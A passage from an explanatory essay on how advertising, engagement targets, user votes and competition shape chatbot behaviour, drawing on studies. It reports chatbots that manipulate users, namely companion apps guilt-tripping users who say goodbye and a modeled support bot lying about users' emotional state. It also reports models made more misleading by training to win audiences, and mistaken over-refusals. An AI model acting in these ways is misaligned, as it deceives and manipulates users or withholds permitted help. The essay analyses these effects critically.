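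Advertising complicates that argument. Digiday reported that Altman said in July 2025 that he was "not totally against ads", and six months later OpenAI announced a trial in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Willison (2026) explains that the ads were to appear in the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not in Plus, Pro or the business plans. OpenAI can therefore earn both a fee and advertising revenue from a Go subscriber.

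In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Reece (2026), in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, doubts that this restraint can last, because a company that earns money from ads will find it hard not to seek more of them. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ad trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In May it announced plans to extend the trial to five more countries, including Japan and Brazil. Stable trust is reassuring about the ads themselves, but it would not show whether the model had become more agreeable, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a chatbot more when it took their side.

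In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. In December, according to the Journal report that Low reproduces, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

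These targets are compatible with OpenAI's promise about time, because a person counts as one daily user whether they use ChatGPT for one minute a day or five hours. But HH did better on return rate, among other measures, so a developer can keep a promise not to maximize time and still select for flattery.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. When users complained that it was cold, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers but kept GPT-5 as the default. This suggests that user approval influences OpenAI's decisions but doesn't fully determine them.

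### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

The clearest evidence of chatbots discouraging people from leaving comes from companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations from three chatbots and found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them. A goodbye gives the app a chance to reply before the user leaves.

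The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, an AI model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. PolyBuzz's companions did this in 59% of cases, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The companion in Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by claims that the companion would suffer without them.

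Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in purpose as well as finances. It's also unclear from the replies whether any company planned them. Character.ai, for example, offers characters created by its users, who may write some of them to be clingy. But a company that chose models by how much time users spent with them could favor clingy companions without intending to.

Two experiments with different participants tested how manipulative replies to a goodbye affect people. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In the second, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated on a 100-point scale whether they would consider giving up the app.

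| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The hint produced about sixteen times as many messages as the neutral reply, but only 82 extra seconds. In a separate experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The hint made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a neutral reply.

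De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot, and some were complaining. A dashboard that counts messages would record all of this as engagement, so continued use can be a poor sign of approval.

A developer that tracked retention as well as message counts would have a reason to drop the cruder tactics and keep the hint. Grabbing the user's arm or pleading with her raised the intent to quit by 24 to 28 points. The hint did not raise it at all, and it kept people in the conversation most effectively. However, people stated these intentions after a single exchange, and they might tire of an app that hints every evening at something it never reveals.

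### Telling users that they need support

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026), a research-in-progress paper, models a subtler way to keep people talking. The developer of an emotional-support chatbot benefits whenever the user stays, whatever state she is in. The user is better off staying if she needs support and leaving if she doesn't. The chatbot can tell whether she is in a bad emotional state, while she knows only how common such states are. It tells her either that she is in a bad state or that she is fine.

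Suppose she is in a bad state 20% of the time and stays only if she thinks the chance of one is at least half. If the chatbot told her nothing, she would always leave. If it were honest, she would stay 20% of the time. The developer can get more by having the chatbot report every bad state truthfully and also claim one in a share *q* of the good cases. She will still stay when she hears the claim if

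0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*) ≥ 0.5

This holds for any *q* up to 0.25. At that limit, in 100 conversations, the chatbot would truthfully report all 20 bad states and falsely report a bad state in 20 of the 80 good cases. Half of its reports of a bad state would be true, which is just enough to persuade her, and engagement would double from 20% to 40%.

In general, if a bad state has probability *p* and the user's threshold is *x*, the most the chatbot can get away with is

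*q* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *x*) / *x*)

and the user stays with probability *p*/*x*. A more skeptical user gets more honest answers. If she stayed only when the chance of a bad state was at least 80%, the chatbot could lie in just 6.25% of the good cases, and engagement would be 25%.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies do not leave the user worse off, but they compare the lying chatbot with one that gives her no information. In their model, with a threshold of one half, each correct decision to stay or leave is worth 0.5 to her. If the chatbot tells her nothing, she always leaves and is right 80% of the time, for an average of 0.40. An honest chatbot would make her right every time and raise the average to 0.50. With the lying chatbot, she is again right 80% of the time and averages 0.40, so the lies remove the entire 0.10 she could have gained from the chatbot's knowledge.

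Pahuja and colleagues also argue that users are safer if they have some sense of their own state. Suppose users' impressions are right 80% of the time. A chatbot that had to convince even users who feel fine could lie in only 6.25% of the good cases, which would again keep 25% of users. The paper treats this as the developer's best strategy, but under its assumptions the chatbot could keep more users by claiming a bad state every time. Users who felt fine would leave, but those who already felt bad, 32% of the total, would stay. The chatbot would then be agreeing with everyone who feels bad, including the half of them who are in fact fine. Self-knowledge would still reduce engagement from 40%, but to 32% rather than 25%.

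The user in this model knows how often the chatbot lies, and only this knowledge limits the lying. A user who believed every claim would always stay, and the developer would lose nothing by having the chatbot make the claim to everyone.

### When return visits are a good sign

People may also come back because the chatbot is useful. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist of 1.58 million consumer messages sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Guidance made up 28.3% of them, writing 28.1% and requests for information 21.3%. Someone who returns to have another email rewritten was probably satisfied with the last one. Returning for more guidance is weaker evidence that the chatbot was useful, because the user may not yet know whether the earlier guidance was good.

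OpenAI and researchers at MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. But it does count against treating long hours of use as evidence that a product is helping.

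Flattery may also lose its appeal. Suppose a candid model keeps 90% of its users each month, while a flattering one keeps 93% in the first month and 88% in every later month, as people tire of the flattery or discover bad advice. After two months the flattering model is still slightly ahead, with 82% of its original users against 81%. After three it is behind, and after a year it has 23% against the candid model's 28%. A developer that ended its test within two months would release the less profitable model. OpenAI described a similar mistake in its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

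For a developer in this position, long-term retention is a better target than the return rate in the first few weeks. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that improving the model may also increase retention more than adding flattery would.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 also suggests that the most devoted users may have limited commercial importance. Fortune (2026) reports that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, roughly 100,000 people, still chose the model each day. That figure understates its appeal, since OpenAI had made another model the default and restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers. Many of the remaining users protested that the replacement was cold, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. A group this small barely affects company-wide retention, so that figure gives a company little reason to keep a model the group loves or drop one that harms it.

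## Why approval pushes against refusals

Flattery mostly harms the person who enjoys it, whereas a refusal often protects somebody else. If the lunch entrepreneur asks the chatbot for ten reviews by invented customers who say a rival's chicken made them ill, and the chatbot refuses, she loses time and may rate the answer badly. The rival never sees the conversation and can't rate it.

Maskin and Tirole worried that a referendum could pass despite serious harm to a minority, and here the people at risk don't even have a vote. Better information wouldn't solve the problem either, since the entrepreneur may know exactly what the reviews would do to her rival and still want them.

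Writing the fake reviews might serve the user's interests, but she would be worse off if every competitor could order fake reviews about her. A model that refuses such requests can therefore serve users better as a group, even though each of them would prefer an exception for their own request. A developer that knows this and drops the refusals to win approval is pandering to users as a group, even if some individual users benefit.

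### How refusals fare in votes

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how refusals affect votes in Chatbot Arena. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand, separating refusals on ethical grounds from technical refusals, in which the model lacks the ability or information to answer. Disclaimers, which state a reservation but still attempt the task, formed separate categories. Pasch then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to 49,938 pairs of answers. On new examples, the classifier chose the right one of five categories 88% of the time.

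Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ordinary answers 36%, with many of the rest ending in ties. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Both models in a pair received the same request, so an unpleasant topic alone doesn't explain the votes.

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. The models declared fewer ties than people did, so the table excludes ties and shows each kind of answer's share of the remaining votes.

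| Kind of answer | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The automated judges rated ethical refusals much more favorably than people did, but technical refusals only slightly more favorably. Pasch attributes the difference to training. Developers teach models to follow safety rules, and a model may then reward the same behavior in others. Replacing human voters with AI graders would therefore weaken the pressure against ethical refusals, though the AI judges still chose the other answer over an ethical refusal most of the time.

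People's preference against refusals is much stronger than their preference for unwarranted agreement. A refusal that wins 14% of decided votes trails by about 1.8 points on a reward model's scale, while a flattering answer that wins 55% leads by only 0.2. A developer that trained on votes alone would therefore discourage refusals far more strongly than it encouraged flattery. This is a good reason to give safety its own reward signal.

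Technical refusals create a related problem, because a model that doesn't know the answer can make one up. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 answers, some correct and some false, with refusals mixed in for most participants. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They also did not consider a system's other answers more accurate because it sometimes refused.

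These participants had no stake in the answers, and they may have rated false answers as less accurate without knowing they were false. But the result suggests a model trained on user satisfaction could learn to guess.

### What a refusal costs in continued use

Users who vote against a refusal don't necessarily stop using the chatbot. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect of refusals on continued use from two public collections of real conversations. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a risky request and refuse a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users wrote back after an answer and after a refusal.

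The study covered 19 combinations of model and user pool, drawn from 15 models. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote back by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

Simply comparing users who were refused with those who weren't would often have overstated how much refusals drive people away, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot replies. Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to write back after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked.

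Writing back is not always a sign of approval, either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, refusals appeared to increase replies, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the original request.

The estimates cover only the next message in a conversation, not whether people cancel a subscription. The users were also unusually likely to be enthusiasts or people testing the models. But Kireyev's method shows how easily a company could measure the commercial cost of refusals in its own product. Labeling the refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, and the company already has the logs. Those logs don't record the harm that refusals prevented, such as fake reviews that were never posted, so a company that manages by its own data will see the commercial cost of refusing much more clearly than the benefit.

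### Mistaken refusals

Users are often right to dislike a refusal. If the entrepreneur asks which bacteria grow in rice left warm overnight, a model that refuses because the question mentions dangerous bacteria protects nobody and makes her lunches less safe.

About 70% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data followed requests that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful. Many of these requests were for something minor, such as a lighthearted joke or a way to cheat in a video game. The tool misses some subtle cases, so the share of mistaken refusals was probably lower than 70% but may still have been large.

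Newer models also make this mistake. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble in imagined situations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. In one task it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The order of the options can't make a question dangerous, so the model was probably reacting to wording in most of those refusals.

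Elsewhere, mistaken refusals are rare. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. But some of the people Opus 5 refused had good reason to ask, including users who wrote as clinicians about a patient's care.

### Telling correction from pandering

A falling refusal rate can mean that a developer is fixing mistakes or that it is giving in to users. Researchers can tell which by giving the old and new versions of the model a set of harmless requests and a set of harmful ones. If refusals fall only on the harmless set, the developer has fixed mistakes. If they also fall on the harmful set, and the developer knew that the new answers could hurt people, the change looks like pandering.

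The overall refusal rate can hide the difference. In this invented example, 99% of requests are harmless.

| Version | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 90% | 20.7% |
| Correction | 5% | 90% | 5.9% |
| Pandering | 5% | 60% | 5.6% |

The two new versions look almost the same overall, but the last one helps with four times as many harmful requests as the others. It would probably do slightly better in an A/B test, because it also satisfies the people who make those requests.

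Researchers using this test need to define refusal carefully. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research requests, sorts responses into five grades from full compliance to no usable response. Its main analysis counts the last grade as a refusal, but a follow-up does not. Researchers also need to consider how serious the harm is. A model that stops refusing to write insults has changed less than one that starts helping people make weapons, even if their refusal rates fall by the same amount.

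The hardest cases are requests that either a harmless or a malicious person could make in the same words. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied such requests by assigning each participant a motive for asking and then showing them a response. A request for classic jokes, for instance, might come from a humorist collecting material for a book or from someone who wanted to offend people.

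The 480 participants preferred full answers whether they were playing someone harmless or someone malicious, and they tended to react worse to a refusal when playing someone malicious. If real users behave this way, they will rate justified refusals at least as harshly as mistaken ones. But the participants were only acting, and the researchers had removed anything harmful from the answers, so nobody was rewarding a dangerous response.

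Real voters distinguish the two kinds of refusal a little better. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when the moderation tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not. Voters gave some credit for a justified refusal, but refusing was still a poor way to win votes.

Asking users whether a refusal was appropriate may not help much. Zheng and colleagues found that participants' views of what was ethical depended heavily on how the chatbot had responded, even after accounting for the motive. People who are not waiting for the answer would judge the refusal more independently.

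### Better wording and partial answers

Developers can make refusals less unpopular while keeping the protection they provide. In Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or more closely related to the request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also reports that users in earlier studies generally preferred refusals that included explanations and alternatives over bare denials.

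Nahar and colleagues found that explaining why the system couldn't answer made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones.

Current models often explain refusals by criticizing the request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied at least partly with 21% of the requests. When they refused, most models usually cited the harm or wrongness of the request rather than company policy or their own limits. Such explanations may be honest, but they can also make users feel ashamed or provoked. Some of the low ratings for ethical refusals may therefore be a reaction to the criticism as well as to the lack of an answer.

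A chatbot can also withhold only the dangerous part of an answer. The entrepreneur might ask how thieves open delivery vans without a key, because she wants to protect her courier's van. The chatbot could explain that some thieves relay the signal from a key inside a building and suggest keeping the key in a shielded pouch, while leaving out the equipment and steps. That would give her what she needs without telling a thief much he could use.

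In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, partial answers like these reduced users' positive impressions less than half as much as flat refusals did. The tested models rarely gave such answers, and the reward models often scored these answers below every other kind of refusal. Some training signals may therefore discourage a response that is safer than a full answer and more popular than a flat refusal.

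OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trains models to give partial answers. Traditional refusal training teaches a model to comply or decline based on the request, while safe-completion training judges the model's answer. The model first learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's safety rules. During reinforcement learning, it earns reward for helping, either directly or by suggesting a safer alternative, and loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity.

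Suppose, as a simplification, that the reward is helpfulness minus severity. If a full explanation of van theft scores 10 for helpfulness and 12 for severity, its reward is −2. A flat refusal gets zero. A partial answer that scores 6 for helpfulness and 1 for severity gets 5, so training would favor it. If only user approval counted, the full explanation would get the highest reward.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer and substantially more helpful than the company's earlier model o3 on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and that GPT-5's mistakes were less severe. By the two-set test, this would be correction rather than pandering, but the evidence comes from the company that built the model. A partial answer can also reveal too much, especially if a user combines several.

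Partial answers also raise a question of honesty. Zheng and colleagues defined theirs as deliberately vague responses that appear cooperative and never mention a refusal. They may be popular partly because users don't notice that something is missing. A developer that chose this style because users rate it highly would be hiding the refusal from them. A chatbot can avoid this by saying that it has left out the operational details, even if that makes the answer less popular.

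### What can outweigh users' approval

Refusals have both risen and fallen, whereas they would decline steadily if developers simply followed users' approval. Kireyev found that successive versions of GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024 first refused more of the riskiest requests and then somewhat fewer. OpenAI's move to safe completions reduced flat refusals. In the gambling tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 refused often, while the earlier Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never did. That increase looks more like an error than a principled decision, but it shows that user approval doesn't always determine how models behave.

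Liability could make developers take account of harm to strangers. For example, a type of answer might be worth $1 to the user but have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a stranger $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is $2, more than the answer is worth, so the model should refuse. If each refusal loses the developer $0.50 in business, it will prefer to refuse only if it expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm. Victims must therefore be able to trace the harm to the chatbot fairly often, and the rival harmed by the fake reviews probably could not.

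Liability can also make a developer too cautious. If the possible harm were $6,000, the expected harm would be $0.60, less than the $1 benefit to the user, so the model should answer. But a fully liable developer would refuse, because answering would cost it $0.60 and refusing only $0.50. In such cases users' dislike of refusals helps offset the developer's caution, but is too weak to prevent the refusal.

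Regulation could require every developer to refuse the same requests, so that none could win users by being more permissive. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes between paired answers to model how people choose among chatbots. They found that companies' proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Uniform rules could remove that advantage and concentrate the market among the proprietary models. Users would lose a useful alternative if the open-source models had been winning harmless requests that the stricter models refused by mistake, but if they had been winning requests for help with fraud, ending that help would be part of the rule's purpose.

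A developer that cares about its reputation has a reason to refuse requests when a single misuse could become a public scandal. This concern offers less protection against small, scattered harms such as fake reviews, which people can rarely trace to a particular chatbot. A developer mainly concerned with its reputation might also refuse harmless requests that would look bad in a screenshot. The two-set test would detect this too, because refusals would rise on harmless requests but not on harmful ones.

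## What competition between developers does to honesty

A developer that cares about its reputation wants its chatbot to seem knowledgeable. This can lead to pandering even if users want only the truth, because people who can't check an answer often judge its source by whether it agrees with what they already think. Competing chatbots can weaken the pressure to pander by giving users a second answer to compare, but they can also strengthen it, because a user who dislikes one chatbot's answer can switch to another.

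### An adviser who wants to seem expert

An expert's concern for reputation can distort advice even without competitors. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose audience compares each report with what later happens. They show that such an expert typically doesn't want to report honestly and can convey only part of their information.

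The lunch entrepreneur's case shows why. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her plan is sound, and she consults one adviser. A good adviser's evidence is right 90% of the time and a weak adviser's 60% of the time. Both kinds are equally common, and advisers don't know which kind they are. This adviser's evidence points against the plan. With an average accuracy of 75%, the probability that the plan is unsound is

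(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

The plan is still more likely to succeed than to fail, so an adviser who predicts success is more likely to look right. If the entrepreneur expects honest reports, a correct report raises her estimate that the adviser is good from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one lowers it to 20%. Her estimate then averages 43% if the adviser claims that the evidence favors the plan, but 37% if the adviser reports the evidence truthfully.

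The adviser therefore gains by hiding a warning that the entrepreneur could have used. The warning would have lowered her confidence from 80% to 57%, perhaps enough for her to test the plan on twenty customers before resigning. Hedging doesn't help the adviser either. If the adviser says, "It will probably work, but my evidence points the other way," she still learns which way the evidence pointed and will hold that against the adviser if the business succeeds.

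In the election model with a single leader, the leader has no reason to pander if the truth is certain to come out, because the leader only has to pick the option more likely to be right. Here, a reason to pander remains even then, because the entrepreneur also needs to hear evidence even when other considerations outweigh it.

### How other sources limit slant

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, apply similar reasoning to news. Consumers who are unsure how good a source is will think better of it when its reports match their expectations. Suppose a good chatbot is always right, a poor one guesses at random, and the entrepreneur thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be either. If she is 80% sure her plan is sound, then even without vanity she should trust a chatbot more when it agrees with her. The probability she assigns to the chatbot being good rises to 0.8 /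 (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, if it calls the plan sound, and falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, if it calls the plan unsound.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media companies slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs for this reason, even though this can leave everyone, including the companies, worse off. The slant is less severe when consumers get independent evidence about the truth. A rival can supply that evidence, which makes it riskier for a newspaper to print what its readers expect.

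However, sources owned by different companies aren't always independent. The entrepreneur might consult a business-planning app and an accounting app that both run on the same model, so the second opinion would add little to the first. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies markets like this, where platforms choose models from outside suppliers and users choose only the platform. It shows that competing platforms can all settle on the same model, especially when one type of user makes up most of the market.

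Competition is also less reliable at promoting accuracy when consumers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* explains that competition can push companies to be accurate when governments or media owners want to distort the news, but that its effect is less clear when consumers want the distortion.

In a hypothetical town, readers are evenly split between two opposing views. Each reader would pay $2 for a newspaper that confirms her view, $1.20 for a balanced one and nothing for one that takes the other side. A single newspaper does best by being balanced, because it can sell to everyone at $1.20 instead of to half the town at $2. But two balanced newspapers would have to compete on price. If each takes a different side instead, it can charge its half of the town $2. Competition then replaces one balanced newspaper with two slanted ones, although someone who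 read both could still piece together the full story.

A chatbot can please users with opposing views by adapting to each one, which a newspaper that prints one edition can't do. Competition would therefore add less of this kind of slant among chatbots than it does in the news.

### Choosing between two answers

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows how side-by-side comparison can restore honesty. In its model, an expert who knows the right answer and a "quack" who knows nothing answer at the same time, and a judge with some rough knowledge of her own picks one of them. Each speaker wants only to be picked, and the judge wants only to pick the expert. The paper's main application is AI training, in which an evaluator compares a chatbot that has the information it needs with one that has to make up a plausible answer.

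Suppose the entrepreneur asks two chatbots how much her business will earn each month. Any figure from a $10,000 loss to a $10,000 profit is equally likely. Only one chatbot has access to the local prices it needs, and she doesn't know which. Her own estimate may be off by up to $5,000, so she can reject any forecast that differs from it by more than that. If she can reject one forecast, she knows to trust the other chatbot, but if she can't reject either, what she knows gives her no reason to prefer one.

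The entrepreneur might then toss a coin, but this would reward safe answers. A forecast of breaking even is within $5,000 of her estimate half the time, while a forecast of a $10,000 profit is that close only a quarter of the time. The uninformed chatbot would therefore do best by forecasting near the middle. If the entrepreneur noticed this, she would start to distrust middling forecasts, which could give the informed chatbot a reason to exaggerate.

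She can solve this by favoring the less expected forecast when both are plausible. In this example, that is the one closer to either end of the range, and the closer it is, the more strongly she should favor it. The table uses Hörner and Onuchic's formulas to show how the uninformed chatbot fares if its rival tells the truth.

| Uninformed chatbot's forecast | Chance it seems plausible | Chance of winning with a coin toss | Chance of winning when plausible, if she favors less expected answers | Overall chance of winning under that rule |
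|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking even | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| $5,000 profit or loss | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| $10,000 profit or loss | 25% | 13% | 83% | 21% |

Under this rule, the uninformed chatbot gains nothing by playing safe, since every forecast gives it the same chance. In the equilibrium that Hörner and Onuchic describe, its guesses have the same distribution as the true answers. The informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, because the truth always falls within the range she considers plausible and a false forecast may not.

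Honesty doesn't guarantee that she picks the right chatbot. If her estimate can be off by a share *ε* of the distance from the middle of the range to either end, the probability that she picks the wrong one is

½ × (*ε* − *ε*²/3)

With *ε* at one half, as in this example, she chooses wrongly about 21% of the time. She can rule out the false forecast 58% of the time, and otherwise she is as likely to be wrong as right. If her estimate were accurate to within $1,000, she would choose wrongly only about 5% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure, including a longer debate or a reward scheme announced in advance, would let her identify the expert more often.

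The result differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's partly because the speakers earn their reward differently. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert cares directly about what the audience believes, and two equally credible speakers would have equally good reputations. Hörner and Onuchic's judge has to choose one speaker, so when the choice is close, she can reward the less expected answer.

Some pandering returns when one chatbot has a better reputation. If the entrepreneur initially thinks the first chatbot is twice as likely as the second to be the informed one, but the first is uninformed, it will keep its forecasts between a $5,000 loss and a $5,000 profit. If the second chatbot is the uninformed one, it will still use the whole range. The informed chatbot tells the truth in either case. The model therefore predicts that when a chatbot with a better reputation invents an answer, it will tend to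 be less extreme than one invented by a rival with a worse reputation.

### What the judge has to want

This judge wants the truth and does not like flattery. That matters most when both answers are plausible, because she has no other reason to prefer one and even a slight liking for good news would decide her choice.

If the entrepreneur always picked the more optimistic of two plausible forecasts and the informed chatbot stayed truthful, the uninformed chatbot would win 25% of the time with any forecast of breaking even or better. It would win about 19% of the time by predicting a $5,000 loss and never by predicting a $10,000 loss. Comparing the chatbots side by side would then reward optimism, although she would still reject forecasts she could rule out from her own knowledge.

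The model also doesn't guarantee that a truth-seeking judge will adopt the right rule, and it has equilibria in which the speakers' answers reveal little or nothing. Hörner and Onuchic cite an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues in which many people failed to identify the expert when comparing expert advice with populist advice. They also cite more encouraging research by Angelucci and Prat on how well people tell true news stories from fake ones. Socioeconomic background, a rough indicator of prior knowledge, mattered up to ten times as much as whether a story suited the reader's politics.

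The model also assumes that one speaker knows more than the other. Two leading developers may both have tests showing that encouragement leads to bad business decisions, and may also know that users like it. If both ship encouraging chatbots, the entrepreneur has no candid answer to choose.

### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 fictional people. Each read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

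El and Zou trained the models in two ways, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had produced it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material.

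The table shows the results for text feedback, which usually won over the audience more often. "Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
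| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A post about a bombing inflated the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior also increased.

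El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off sound steeper than these figures suggest. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, not that customers bought 6.3% more. The deception figure is a relative increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches in a test set of 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the summary's election figures combine results from different models. The social media figures come from the same model and training method, and they show the clearest harm, with Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripling.

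The simulated audience seems to have been a reasonable guide to what persuades people. In El and Zou's test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. El and Zou did not test whether training on human choices would make a model equally misleading. They acknowledge that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims.

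The harm also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the fictional people's life stories with details such as age, education and income, training still helped the models win. Sales misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

The experiment compares models before and after training, not markets with few and many competitors. A monopolist could train on the same audience's choices and get the same result. The experiment shows that training a model to win over an audience can reward deception when the audience judges only the message. Competition matters to the extent that it gives developers a stronger reason to train this way.

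Penalizing dishonesty can change the result. In *Moloch's Bargain*, sellers faced no later consequences for false claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a marketplace in which AI merchants invent product features under competitive pressure and the platform can't tell which claims are true. When the platform lowered merchants' reputations in response to customer complaints, an imperfect signal, merchants that lost sales because of their false claims made fewer of them. Simply describing the same penalty in the merchants' instructions did not have this effect.

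### Buyers who can check the results

Many business customers can check an answer before they commit to a supplier. A company choosing a model to sort invoices, for example, can test several on last year's invoices and count the mistakes. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, model a market in which each user picks a provider whose prediction is correct for her, choosing at random if there is more than one. With two providers, each one's market share is

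½ × (its accuracy + the share of users for whom it alone is correct)

If both providers use the same model and it is 80% accurate, each gets 40% of users and the other 20% get no correct answer. One provider might switch to a model that is only 75% accurate but is correct for 15% of users whom the first model fails. Its share rises to 45% and its rival's to 50%, and 95% of users now get a correct answer from at least one provider. Competition makes one provider less accurate but leaves users better off, because they can tell which provider gives them correct answers.

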